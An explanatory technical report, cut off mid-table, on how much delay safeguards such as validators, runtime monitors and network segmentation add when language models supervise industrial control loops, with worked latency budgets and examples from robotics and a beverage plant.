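# The cost in speed of oversight, runtime verification and network segmentation in industrial systems that use language models

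## Factory control and the place of language models in it

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a bottling line, a refinery or a power substation. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text in response to text. Engineers have begun to connect them to OT to write control programs, explain faults and, in some experiments, choose how a machine should run. A model that can issue commands can issue wrong ones, either by mistake or because an attacker has fed it misleading text, so engineers put checks between the model and the machinery. The checks take time, and some can stop production when nothing is wrong. How much the delay matters depends on how quickly the equipment needs a response, which in a factory can range from microseconds to days.

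### Sensors, controllers and the scan cycle

Automatic control works in loops. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the temperature in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the value the operators want, and computes a correction. An actuator (a valve, a motor, a breaker) carries out the correction, and the sensor measures again. These loops are sometimes nested, so that one supplies the setpoint for another, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. For example, a slow loop might compute the temperature a reactor should hold, while a fast one moves the steam valve to hold it. The slower level, called the supervisory layer, chooses setpoints and operating modes for the fast controllers. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes across the two levels, and notes that people may be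 unable to meet the timing requirements reliably, which is one reason to automate.

The controller is very often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats one routine for as long as it runs. According to Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2014), a manual for one of the company's PLC families, the PLC starts a timer, copies the state of all its inputs into memory, runs the control program on that copy, writes the results to its outputs, and checks the timer before starting again. Each pass is called a scan cycle. *Inside a PLC*, an explainer from the electronics distributor Rapid Online, gives typical scan times of 1 to 20 milliseconds (ms).

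Cycle time varies even in this simple machine. In Siemens's example, it ranges from 7 to 12 ms because the program can take different branches and more urgent tasks, including network communication, interrupt it. The reaction to an event can also take longer than one cycle. If a switch closes just after the PLC has copied its inputs, the program does not read the change until the next pass, and the output changes only at the end of that pass. At 12 ms per cycle, the reaction can take nearly 24 ms, plus any delay in the sensor or the wiring.

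PLCs limit how long a scan can take. The default limit on the Siemens controllers is 150 ms, and the engineer can change it. If a scan exceeds the limit, the PLC calls an error routine. If the engineer has not supplied one, or if the cycle is still unfinished after a second period of the same length, the PLC goes into its STOP state. At the default settings, a program that hangs for 300 ms therefore takes the controller out of service. Rockwell Automation's *Execution Rules* describes a milder response, in which the device sets an overrun flag and carries on, though the application "no longer runs in real time". In either case, a PLC program cannot sensibly pause for several seconds to wait for a language model. It has to send the request, keep scanning, and pick up the answer in a later cycle.

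Some equipment runs on much shorter control cycles than an ordinary PLC. In a printing press or a machine tool, a motion controller sends new target positions to the drives and receives their actual positions in every communication cycle. *5G for Automation in Industry* (2019), a paper from 5G-ACIA, an industry alliance for wireless networks in factories, reports that the wired networks used for this support cycles shorter than 50 microseconds. About two hundred such cycles fit into one 10 ms PLC scan.

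### Hard, soft and merely fast

A deadline is the latest time at which a response is still useful or safe. In hard real time, a late answer is a failure even if it is correct. In soft real time, a late answer is less useful but still has some value. For example, a suggestion for saving energy that arrives ten minutes late saves less energy but causes no damage.

One example of a hard deadline is the safety light curtain, a row of light beams in front of a dangerous machine. When a hand breaks a beam, the machine has to stop. According to 5G-ACIA's *Key 5G Use Cases and Requirements* (2020), certain safety functions of this kind may need a response within 1 ms. The control system also polls the safety equipment regularly to check that it still works. If the reply is late or missing, the drives stop, and the machine stays still until somebody clears the fault at the operator panel. A late message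 is therefore enough to halt production even when nobody is near the beams, and the cost rises steeply when other machines are linked to the one that stopped.

Power grids have hard time limits too. SEL, which makes protection equipment for grids, gives 20 ms as the worst case for exchanging the signals that clear an electrical fault. SEL adds that an email or a web page can arrive 200 to 400 ms late without causing trouble.

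5G-ACIA instead classifies applications by speed, without considering the consequences of delay. It uses "hard" for anything that needs milliseconds or less, "soft" for about one second, and "non-real-time" for several seconds. It classes driverless vehicles as "soft", yet warns that a delayed camera signal from a large remotely controlled vehicle in a chemical plant could lead to a serious accident. The consequence of a late response is a better test of whether a plant can tolerate the delay a safeguard adds, so this report uses "hard" and "soft" in that sense from here on.

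A real-time system must reliably meet its deadline, whether that deadline is short or long. A controller that answers in 2 ms on average but takes 400 ms once an hour is unfit for a 20 ms deadline. One that always takes four minutes is fast enough if the deadline is five minutes. Meeting a hard deadline depends on tail latency, the delay of the slowest responses, which an average can hide. NIST advises anyone who uses the term "real time" to state the units, because they depend heavily on the application.

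Many systems tolerate a brief lapse in communication. Network engineers use "survival time" for how long an application can continue without an expected message. In 5G-ACIA's worked example, the survival time is two message intervals, so two missing messages in a row do no harm, but a third counts as a service failure. A message that arrives after its permitted window also counts as lost.

### The levels of a plant

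The Purdue model is the usual way to describe everything above the individual control loop. A team led by Theodore Williams at Purdue University published it in 1992, according to Mustard in *Excerpt #2*, from the book *Industrial Cybersecurity Case Studies and Best Practices*. The model sorts a plant's functions into levels, from physical equipment at the bottom to business offices at the top. Lower levels have shorter planning horizons and must respond faster.

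The table below follows the version of the model in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other bodies. Most of the time scales come from the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a summary of an industrial standard that incorporates the Purdue levels. The time scale for the lowest levels comes from a Federal Facilities Council white paper on the security of those levels.

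| Level | What belongs there | Typical time scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Milliseconds to seconds (Federal Facilities Council) |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Milliseconds to seconds (Federal Facilities Council); 1 to 20 ms for a PLC scan (Rapid Online) |
| 2: local supervisory | Operator screens and the systems that oversee one line or process | Under a second for automatic control (OPC Foundation); every 5 or 60 seconds, for example, when a control centre polls distant sites (NIST) |
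| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management and databases of past measurements | Seconds to days (OPC Foundation) |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business | Planning, logistics and data analysis | Days to months (OPC Foundation) |

The OPC Foundation puts PLCs at Level 2 and CISA puts them at Level 1, so the sub-second figure applies to both rows. "Real time" at Level 3 means that information is available a few seconds after the event, while at Level 4 it means daily, or within a few hours of the end of a shift.

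Mustard points out that the levels describe functions, regardless of where the hardware is. An LLM that chooses setpoints therefore does a supervisory job whether it runs in a distant data centre or in a cabinet beside the machine. Mustard also says that a plant must be designed to operate without Level 4, Level 3 or Level 2, and that if it loses Level 1, it must either keep running safely or shut down. In such a plant, the lower control loops keep running on their last settings even if an LLM in an upper level is slow or fails.

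### Why an LLM is slow, and unevenly slow

An LLM writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each new token depends on those before it, so a long answer takes longer than a short one. Roughly:

response time ≈ network and queueing time + time to read the prompt + (tokens generated ÷ tokens per second)

Every term in a model's response time varies. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which may be a few lines for an easy question and thousands of tokens for a hard one. Requests to a hosted model must cross a network to the provider's data centre, may queue behind other customers' requests, and occasionally fail. A small model on a computer inside the plant avoids that trip and the queue, but it still generates token by token, usually on weaker hardware. CISA adds that LLM engineers usually build in randomness, so the same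 prompt may produce different responses of different lengths.

The round numbers here are illustrative, not measurements of any product, and leave out the time to read the prompt. A hosted model that generates 100 tokens per second, with half a second of network and queueing time, delivers a 50-token command in 1 second. If it reasons for 2,000 tokens first, the command takes 21 seconds. A local model at 40 tokens per second with no network delay needs 1.25 seconds for the bare command and about 51 seconds with the reasoning, so running the model on site does not by itself make it faster. A model would have to generate 5,000 tokens per second to fit the bare command into a 10 ms scan, and that would leave no time in the scan for anything else.

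These figures are consistent with the ranges in a recent survey of LLMs in control systems, *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026). The survey puts LLM supervision at seconds to minutes and classes operation in milliseconds as infeasible. Models trained to output robot movements directly fall in between, at under a second. The ranges are categories for sorting the literature, so they can't be used to predict how a particular 2026 model would perform on a particular plant's hardware. Du and Chan mention that a self-hosted model on a small embedded processor could shorten the interval between calls, though it would be less capable. Faster chips would reduce every figure here, but answers would still vary in length, and a hard deadline has to allow for the slowest one.

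### What LLMs do in industry

A slow model is easiest to use outside the running plant. Du and Chan describe several systems in which an LLM writes PLC code and conventional tools verify it before anyone loads it onto a controller. Whether the model takes a second or an hour hardly matters at that stage. They consider this kind of design work the easiest to deploy and the one with the strongest guarantees, since the checking is finished before the code reaches equipment.

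In a second group of systems, the LLM supervises a running process by selecting setpoints, limits or operating modes, and a conventional controller handles the rest of the control. Researchers have connected LLMs to data from digital twins (simulations of a particular plant, kept in step with its real state) to control modular production lines, and have used them to explain machine faults. In a third group, the model controls the equipment directly. One study tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o as the climate controller of a greenhouse with live plants. A greenhouse warms and cools slowly enough for the delay to be acceptable, but Du and Chan consider direct control rarely the better choice elsewhere. They report that pre-trained LLMs are increasingly taking supervisory roles in industrial control, but much of the work they review consists of demonstrations and simulations, which are better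 evidence of what researchers can build than of how many factories use such systems.

Across all of this work Du and Chan find one arrangement recurring, with the LLM as a slow supervisor above a fast controller. In simplified form, the command to the equipment at time *t* is

*u*(*t*) = *κ*(*x*(*t*); *θ*(*t*ₖ))

Here *x*(*t*) is the present state of the plant, *κ* is the controller's fixed rule, and *θ*(*t*ₖ) is the set of parameters, such as setpoints, that the LLM supplied at its last successful call. The controller uses fresh measurements every few milliseconds, and a slow LLM does not delay it. The LLM's parameters stay constant until the next call succeeds, so a timeout leaves the old ones in force. They are based on measurements at least as old as the model's response time, so a model that takes 20 seconds supplies setpoints suited to the plant's state 20 seconds earlier.

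Du and Chan treat a wrong answer from the LLM as a disturbance, like a gust of wind against an aircraft. If the fast loop stays stable under limited disturbances, and the LLM's errors are limited in size, then the plant's deviation is also limited, and it grows with the size of the errors and the time between calls. They offer this as a template, not a theorem, and name the widespread lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The argument depends heavily on the errors being limited, and nothing in the way an LLM generates text ensures that a wrong setpoint will be close to the right one. Something outside the model therefore has to impose the limit, which may add delay.

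### The 2025 joint guidance

Government advice is more cautious about where LLMs belong. Agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including CISA, published guidance on 3 December 2025. They observe that plants typically use predictive machine learning, which forecasts or classifies from sensor data, at Levels 0 to 3, and LLMs at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. This is a description of common practice more than a rule. It still differs from the research, because the supervisors in Du and Chan's survey set parameters for running equipment, which is a Level 2 or 3 job.

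The agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT. They add that these requirements vary greatly between sectors and matter more when the AI takes an active part in control. They advise owners to test latency before deployment and to keep a way of reverting to conventional automation or manual operation. They also warn that false alarms from an AI system can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators.

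Their firmest statement is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. By safety they mean the prevention of physical harm. The reason they give is reliability, since an LLM can hallucinate, or produce a plausible but false answer. This objection would apply even to a model that met every deadline.

The guidance also recommends sending data out of the OT network without giving AI systems standing access into it, and limiting active control by AI where no human is in the loop. It is not binding and does not change existing legal duties. In its announcement of the guidance, the US National Security Agency, a co-author, encourages operators to integrate AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

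Owners who let an LLM's output reach their equipment have four main kinds of protection. Validation checks each proposed command against plant rules, in a simulation or with a second model before the equipment acts on it. Runtime monitoring compares the behaviour of the process with a formal specification and can hand control to a simple, trusted controller when the two diverge. Human approval holds a command until an operator accepts it. Network segmentation divides the plant's network into zones and restricts traffic between them, so that taking over the LLM does not give an intruder a path to every controller.

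## Latency budgets and the critical path

A safeguard that takes one second may be harmless on one machine and unusable on another. The difference lies in what has to wait for it. Engineers work this out with a latency budget, which divides the deadline among the steps between an event and the machine's response:

sensing + computing + checking + communication + actuation ≤ deadline

Any time left over is slack. A new safeguard fits if it takes no longer than the slack.

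The total latency includes only the critical path, the chain of steps that must finish before the equipment can act. If two steps run at the same time and the machine needs both results, only the slower one counts. For example, a 5 ms check that runs alongside a 30 ms image classifier adds no delay if it doesn't depend on the classifier's output. Logging a command also adds no delay, unless the equipment waits for the write to finish.

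### Why the slowest case counts

Latency is the time one response takes, and jitter is the variation in latency from one response to the next. For a hard deadline, even the slowest responses (the tail latency) have to fit within the budget, because fast responses do not make up for a late one.

Suppose a check takes 1 ms in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 500 ms in the remaining one. Its average is about 1.5 ms, well within a 20 ms allowance, but on a machine that makes ten decisions a second, it would still overrun that allowance about 36 times an hour.

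The chance of an overrun grows with the number of steps. If each of five steps overruns its allowance once in 1,000 times, up to 5 responses in 1,000 contain an overrun. Some of those will still meet the deadline because another step finished early, but nobody can count on that. For a hard deadline, the safe method is to add up the worst-case times of all the steps, although the total is pessimistic because the worst cases rarely coincide. For a soft deadline, it may be enough to time the whole chain and accept that a small share of responses will be late.

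Jitter, or variation in delay, can cause trouble even when every response is on time. On a conveyor belt, an engineer can easily allow for a constant delay by mounting the arm where the item will be when the arm moves. If the delay varies, so does the item's position at that moment. One remedy is to hold early responses until a fixed time, which removes the jitter but makes every response take as long as the slowest.

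### A packaging line

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A packaging line passes 600 units a minute, or one every 100 ms. A sensor inspects each unit, a small classifier decides whether it is faulty, and a reject arm must push faulty units off the belt within 80 ms. The table lists the longest time each step can take.

| Step | Time | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing | 10 ms | 10 ms |
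| Classifier | 30 ms | 40 ms |
| Communication | 2 ms | 42 ms |
| Reject arm | 20 ms | 62 ms |
| Slack | 18 ms | 80 ms |

A rule check that takes 0.2 ms, such as one that confirms that the classifier's output is a valid number and that the arm is free to move, fits easily into the slack. An AI judge, a second language model that assesses whether a command is acceptable, would have to be about 67 times faster to fit if it takes 1.2 seconds. Twelve units pass in 1.2 seconds, so the faulty one is well beyond the arm before the judge finishes.

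Ordinary equipment can also use up the slack. The table leaves out any wait for a PLC scan. With the 12 ms cycle in Siemens's example, a reaction can take nearly 24 ms, so the line would miss its deadline even without safeguards. With a 5 ms cycle, it could take nearly 10 ms, leaving about 8 ms of slack.

The engineer could also extend the deadline by moving the arm farther from the sensor. About 1.3 seconds of travel between them would give the judge time to assess each unit. But units would still arrive every 100 ms, so the system would need to run about twelve judgements at once and track which verdict belonged to which unit.

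A faster solution is to take the language model out of the individual decisions. Suppose an LLM only revises the reject threshold, the score at which the classifier treats a unit as faulty, once a minute. The same 1.2 seconds now takes 2% of the interval, and the line keeps working with the old threshold in the meantime. A 1.2-second AI judge, which is far too slow to approve each movement of the arm, can also review the new threshold before it takes effect, bringing the total to 4%.

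### Checks beside the critical path

A check on the critical path can prevent an action because the equipment waits for the result. A check off the path works on a copy of the data while the equipment keeps running, so it adds no delay but may find harm only after it has happened. If the AI judge reviewed the packaging line's decisions this way, it would spot a wrongly accepted unit 1.2 seconds late, when the unit might already be in a box.

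Such a check can still prevent harm that develops slowly. The condition is:

time to detect + time to respond < time until harm

A monitor that needs thirty seconds is fast enough for a tank that takes ten minutes to overheat, but too slow for a press closing on someone's hand. Sometimes engineers can create the extra time by making the first action reversible. For example, a second gate farther down the packaging line could divert a unit after the judge's verdict arrived. The arm could then act without waiting for the verdict, though the judge would still be on the gate's critical path.

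The two positions also differ in what happens when the check stops working. If the equipment can't act without the check's approval, production halts, which is safe on many machines but expensive on most. If the check runs beside the path, production continues unchecked, possibly for days, unless something else monitors the check.

### Two-speed designs

An LLM that sets a threshold for a fast classifier is a simple two-speed design. Du and Chan found a similar pattern recurring in industrial control, with a slow supervisor above a fast controller. Robotics has some of the most detailed published rates for such designs, because a moving robot cannot pause halfway through a reach while a large model runs.

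The case for two speeds is that different kinds of information go out of date at different rates. According to *Leap-VLA* (2026), the meaning of a scene, such as which objects are present and what the task requires, changes about once a second. Reacting to contact or to a moving object takes 20 to 50 updates a second. *UniFS* (2026) reports that robots that run a large model for every decision manage only 1 to 10 updates a second.

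Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, measured the effect of taking the large model off the critical path. In their humanoid robot, which has dexterous hands, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, interprets the scene and the instruction. A smaller network called the action head uses that interpretation and a fresh camera image to produce the movements. On the team's graphics card, preparing the image took 15 ms, the action head took 35 ms, and the vision-language model took between 53 and 193 ms, depending on its size.

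If the robot waits for all three steps, it can update only about four times a second with the largest model. In DASH, the action head uses the most recent interpretation available instead of waiting for a new one. Its critical path is therefore 15 + 35 = 50 ms, or 20 updates a second, regardless of the slow model's size.

| Slow model (billions of parameters) | Latency if the robot waits | Updates per second if it waits | Updates per second with DASH | Simulated success, waiting | Simulated success, DASH |
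| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 103 ms | 9.7 | 20 | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 132 ms | 7.6 | 20 | 66.4% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 183 ms | 5.5 | 20 | 63.6% | 69.5% |
| 8 | 243 ms | 4.1 | 20 | 62.7% | 65.9% |

The simulator normally freezes the world while the model computes, so delay doesn't affect the results. The team changed it to keep the world moving during computation, and any test of a safeguard's delay needs the same change. The success rates come from 250 attempts per configuration. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of each difference in success rate is roughly four percentage points, so the gain in update rate is much better established than the gain in success.

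In this design, the action head works from an out-of-date interpretation. When Wang and colleagues took the model off the critical path without changing the training, the success rate was slightly lower than with waiting at three of the four model sizes and no higher at the fourth. The gains appeared only after they trained the action head on old interpretations deliberately paired with new images. The action head also needed its own up-to-date view. With the 4-billion-parameter model, success rose from 55.0% to 69.5% when the action head had its own image encoder. A factory controller that received setpoints from an LLM but no fresh sensor readings would have a similar weakness.

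On the real robot, DASH completed 23 of 24 pick-and-place trials, against 16 of 24 for the version that waits. The waiting version also joined successive movement plans as if they arrived at a fixed interval, while DASH measured the actual interval. The researchers attribute the gap to this second difference, because assuming a fixed interval made the robot jerk whenever a plan came early or late. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of jitter than the effect of latency. The objects also mostly stayed still, and the team has not yet tested faster-moving scenes.

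Other robot developers have also divided the work between layers that run at different speeds. *NebulaVLA* (2026) runs its planner about 10 times a second and its controller about 20 times. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, describes three layers. The slowest interprets the scene and sets goals, at a rate the company does not give. The middle layer sends out target joint positions 200 times a second, and the fastest handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports that Figure published results for a later version, Helix 2.5, in September 2026. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a looser link, in which a reasoning model calls separate robot controllers as software tools.

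### A clean-in-place system in a beverage plant

Factories can be more cautious and give the slow model no control. *Hybrid AI and LLM-Enabled Agent-Based Real-Time Decision Support Architecture* (González-Potes, Martínez-Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-month deployment at the VivaWild Beverages plant. The deployment covers the clean-in-place system, which washes tanks and pipes without taking them apart by pumping rinses, alkaline solution and sanitizer through them.

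The existing PLCs run the cleaning programs in cycles of 50 to 100 ms, and the team left their control logic unchanged. Above them, a rule-based supervisor compares temperature, flow and other measurements with fixed limits and can send an emergency stop to the PLCs. It is designed to respond within 100 ms. A 7-billion-parameter language model on a computer inside the plant answers operators' questions, such as why the flow is lower than usual, and the design allows it 1 to 2 seconds. The model can read the process data but cannot issue commands, so the cleaning continues if the model is slow or crashes. Safety-related requests bypass the model and go to the supervisor.

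The system monitored 24 cleaning runs, and the researchers analyzed three contrasting ones in detail. In the worst of the three, the alkaline wash spent almost no time within its prescribed ranges. The supervisor detected the problem, since its labels nearly always matched the actual conditions, but the wash stayed out of range. The run still finished within regulatory limits, and the researchers treated the alerts as a reason to inspect the equipment. This is roughly what one should expect from a check beside the critical path, which informs the staff and leaves the correction to them.

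Alerts in that run came a median of 35 to 36 seconds after a critical condition began. The supervisory software, not the language model, caused the delay by waiting for sustained evidence so that a brief sensor spike would not set off an alert. At the longest PLC cycle, 35 seconds is 350 scans. González-Potes and colleagues consider the delay acceptable because the liquids respond slowly and operators still had time to act. On the packaging line, 350 units would pass in the same 35 seconds.

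Making the alerts faster would probably produce more false ones. During the final rinse of the same run, the supervisor's status label changed about ten times a minute as the process moved in and out of its limits. The researchers suggest more smoothing, which would tend to delay alerts further. They also report medians from only a few episodes, so the deployment is weak evidence about tail latency, but it does show that a plant can add an LLM to a running process without putting the model on the critical path.

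### When the slow layer sends a harmful setpoint

A two-speed design prevents a slow model from delaying the controller, but it does not by itself stop a good controller from promptly following a bad setpoint.

In another illustrative case, a tank is at 70 °C, and its contents spoil above 90 °C. An LLM that sets the target temperature once a minute misreads a report and sets the target to 95 °C. The controller works correctly and heats the tank by 0.5 °C per second, so the contents spoil after 40 seconds, before the LLM's next call. A monitor beside the critical path starts to react at 80 °C, which the tank reaches after 20 seconds. If the monitor takes 35 seconds to raise an alert, as in the beverage plant, the alert comes 15 seconds after the contents spoil.

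Checking the setpoint itself works much better here. If the highest permitted setpoint is 85 °C, a simple comparison can reject the request before it reaches the controller. The comparison is on the critical path for changing the setpoint, which happens once a minute, but not on the one for controlling the heater, so it adds no delay to the fast loop.

Limiting how quickly the setpoint can change also helps. At 2 °C per minute, the tank would need ten minutes to reach 90 °C. The monitor would start to react after five minutes and raise its alert 35 seconds later, leaving more than four minutes for someone to step in. But the limit would also slow legitimate changes, so a planned rise of 20 °C would take ten minutes instead of 40 seconds. Changes in the safe direction, such as cooling an overheated tank, should be exempt.

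Keeping the last parameters when the LLM times out is sensible if those parameters were good. But if the LLM sends harmful parameters and then crashes, they stay in force indefinitely. An expiry time would return the controller to a known safe setpoint, though any network fault longer than the expiry time would then disturb production.

It is tempting to hope that a clever fast layer will correct the slow one. *DSDyn-VLA* (2026), a robot design with a planner that runs 2 to 3 times a second and a corrector that runs about 30 times, shows why this is doubtful. Its action at each moment is a sum:

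final action = slow plan + fast correction

The correction handles disturbances while the robot carries out the plan. If it can shift the hand by at most 5 mm (an illustrative figure) and the plan is wrong by 100 mm, the hand still ends up at least 95 mm from where it should be. A corrector with no such limit could cancel a bad plan, but it could also cancel a good one, so it would need an independent way to tell them apart. Similarly, Figure's fastest layer tracks the joint targets it receives and keeps the robot balanced, but a balanced robot can still put the wrong object in the wrong place.

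Neither of the deployments with detailed results settles the matter. Wang and colleagues tested old interpretations of the scene, but not false or malicious ones. The beverage plant's design requires the rule-based supervisor to approve every command before the equipment acts on it. However, the language model only gave advice, so it never sent a setpoint for the supervisor to block.

Fixed limits also miss a setpoint within the permitted range but wrong for the current conditions. A temperature of 84 °C might be fine for a full tank but damaging for a nearly empty one. To catch that error, a check must account for the plant's current state and how the command would change it.

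## Checking a proposed action against a model of the plant

Checking a proposed action against a model of the plant can catch a setpoint that is within its fixed limits but wrong for the plant's current state. The LLM only makes proposals, and a separate program called the validator decides which go ahead. Validation takes time, especially if the LLM has to write more than one proposal.

### Propose, check, try again

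Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, describe the loop as a way to recover from faults such as a failed pump or a blocked valve:

1. Software collects the plant's state, the detected fault and the relevant engineering information, and puts them into a prompt.
2. The LLM proposes an action in a fixed format.
3. The validator accepts or rejects the proposal.
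4. If the validator accepts, the control system carries out the action. If it rejects, the software adds the reason to the prompt and the LLM tries again, which is called reprompting.
5. If the LLM uses up its permitted number of tries, control passes to a fallback that engineers designed in advance.

In the simulated chemical plant of *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), the LLM returns up to three commands and a justification as JSON, a text format that ordinary software can check more reliably than prose. The LLM can change a setpoint or the feed rate, start a standby pump, operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. A preliminary check rejects commands for a nonexistent pump or a setpoint outside its permitted range. The plant could carry out any command that passes, but the command may still be a bad idea.

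The digital twin is often part of the loop before any checking starts. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes a twin that gives the LLM its information about the plant and turns the LLM's structured output into operations on the equipment. If such a twin no longer matches the plant, the LLM starts from wrong information.

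The wording of a rejection affects how long the loop runs. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues recommends stating which limit the proposal broke, by how much, and on which actuator. A message such as "The cooling valve is already fully open" gives the LLM more information for revising its proposal than "rejected" does.

### Rules or a simulation

A symbolic validator compares the proposal with a written description of the plant. It can confirm that the named pump exists, that the plant may go directly from one operating mode to another, and that the open valves match the chosen mode. These checks are fast, give the same answer every time, and catch every violation that the description covers, but they cannot predict what the plant will do next.

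A simulation-based validator copies the plant's state into a digital twin, applies the proposed action there and runs the simulation forward. Suppose deposits have built up in a reactor's cooling jacket and the temperature is rising. The LLM proposes a lower temperature setpoint, which a symbolic validator would accept because the number is within its permitted range. But the cooling valve is already fully open, so the reactor can't get any cooler, and a validator would find this only by running the simulation. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested this fault on a simulated reactor. The recovery that worked was to reduce the flow of ingredients, which generates less heat but also less product.

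The tutorial recommends symbolic checks for switching between operating modes and simulation for adjusting setpoints. Many recoveries need a symbolic check of the new mode and then a simulation of the setpoints within it. Symbolic checks are fast enough that the loop can make many tries. Even a short simulation can take up most of the time in each try, so a loop that uses simulation has to be limited to fewer tries.

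A simulation also needs a pass mark. One version of OperAItor uses a safety margin, which for an upper limit is:

margin = (limit − value) ÷ (limit − normal value)

A variable's margin is 1 at its normal value and 0 at its limit. The validator simulates the next 30 minutes twice, with the proposed action and without it. It rejects the action if any variable crosses a limit, or if the smallest margin is more than 0.2 lower than it would be with no action. The tank in the earlier example normally sits at 70 °C, and its contents spoil above 90 °C. If it would peak at 80 °C with no action, its smallest margin is 0.5. If the proposed action would raise the peak to 85 °C, the smallest margin is 0.25. The validator rejects the action because the margin is 0.25 lower, even though 85 °C is below the limit.

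In one OperAItor scenario, a drum that collects liquid from a distillation column springs a leak. Without intervention, the plant stops about 36 minutes later. An LLM without a validator lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the controller drew liquid out faster and the plant stopped after about 13 minutes. When a digital twin checked the proposals, the system instead cut the plant's throughput and raised a temperature setpoint, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

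The forecast's accuracy depends on the model. A twin can test an action only against faults that somebody has modelled, as Vyas and colleagues point out, so it can't usefully check an action when a new kind of fault occurs. OperAItor's twin is an exact copy of the simulated plant, including the fault itself. A real twin would have errors in its physics and in its estimate of the plant's current state, so these results are close to a best case. The 30-minute horizon also limits what the check can catch. In another scenario, a faulty pressure sensor takes more than three hours to stop the plant, and a 30-minute forecast made soon after the fault would end long before the shutdown.

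### How many tries it takes

Let *p* be the probability that the validator accepts a try, and *N* the maximum number of tries. The loop always makes one try. It makes another only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − *p*, and a third only if both fail, which has probability (1 − *p*)² if the tries are independent. Adding these up gives the expected number of tries:

1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + … + (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ) ÷ *p*

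If each try has a 0.8 probability of acceptance and takes 4 seconds, a loop limited to five tries needs 1.25 tries on average, or 5 seconds. The worst case is 20 seconds. About one decision in 625 takes that long, and one in 3,125 ends with no accepted action. A plant with a hard deadline has to allow for the full 20 seconds plus the time the fallback needs. The 20-second limit holds only if the software cuts off any try that runs past 4 seconds.

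The time per try is easy to underestimate because an LLM provider's quoted response time covers only the call. In the fault-recovery tests by Vyas and colleagues, a single LLM call took about 2 to 3 seconds, but whole runs averaged between 33 and 52 seconds. Much of the rest went to retrieving plant data, simulating, checking and coordinating the software. One of the two test plants also needed several decisions per run.

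The formula assumes that each try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. An experiment in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) can test this assumption. Vyas and Mercangöz generated random state machines, maps of operating modes and the permitted moves between them, and asked LLMs for a route from a faulty mode to normal operation. A checker followed each route and reported any forbidden move, and the LLM could try again up to five times.

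On the largest maps, with 25 modes, OpenAI's GPT-4o found a valid route on the first try in 80% of cases and eventually in all of them. It needed 0.25 extra tries on average, exactly as the formula predicts. A small version of Meta's Llama model succeeded on the first try in 25% of cases, and five more tries raised this only to 30%. If its tries had been independent, it would have succeeded in about 82% of cases within those six tries. It also took 37 seconds per case on average, against 4 for GPT-4o. There were only 20 maps of each size, but the gap between 30% and 82% is far too large to be due to chance.

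The retries mostly repeated a route the model had already tried, despite an instruction in the prompt to avoid those routes. The models also ran at minimum randomness, so a retry could differ from the last attempt only through the added feedback. Retrying probably also helped less because some maps were harder than others. If a model can easily solve a quarter of the problems and almost never solves the rest, its average success rate is about 25%, but retrying hardly helps.

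The same thing happened with physical faults. In one reactor test, the cooling valve stuck nearly closed. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini found an acceptable action on its first try in four of ten runs, and reprompting fixed none of the other six. If each try had an independent 40% chance of success, four more tries would have fixed about 87% of them. The newer GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs, typically after about two reprompts. Vyas and colleagues conclude that reprompting corrects occasional slips but not a systematic error in the model's reasoning.

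A loop should therefore stop early when the same mistake recurs. The tutorial suggests limiting how often one kind of failure can recur, not just the total number of tries. If the LLM has twice requested cooling that the valve cannot supply, a third request will probably fail too, and the time could be better spent on the fallback or given to the operator.

The acceptance probability also depends on how strict the validator is. In one set of OperAItor runs, the twin accepted only 3% of first proposals, because a proposal had to return the plant fully to normal operation. If every try had that probability, a loop limited to four tries would make 3.8 of them on average, and 89% of decisions would end with no accepted proposal. In that case, OperAItor carries out the best rejected proposal, provided its forecast is better than that of doing nothing. Without such a rule, a strict validator would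 leave the plant with no action after a long delay.

### Two heaters that would not wait

Even a correct estimate of the delay does not account for what happens in the plant in the meantime. In the same 2025 study, Vyas and Mercangöz tested the loop on real hardware, using two small laboratory heaters set far enough apart that they did not warm each other. A fan constantly cooled one heater to imitate a fault. The LLM had to set each heater's power to keep their average temperature at a target.

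One check tested whether the proposed heater powers would bring the average closer to the target over the next 30 seconds. Another confirmed that each power was between 0 and 0.3 watts. If a check failed, the system prompted the language model again, and after a fixed number of rounds it applied the best action it had found. The researchers then repeated the experiment on a digital twin of the heaters.

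| | Physical heaters | Digital twin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions timed | 53 | 148 |
| Mean decision time | 34.18 s | 12.49 s |
| Standard deviation | 16.86 s | 8.85 s |
| Shortest and longest | 10.58 s and 72.69 s | 5.12 s and 93.00 s |

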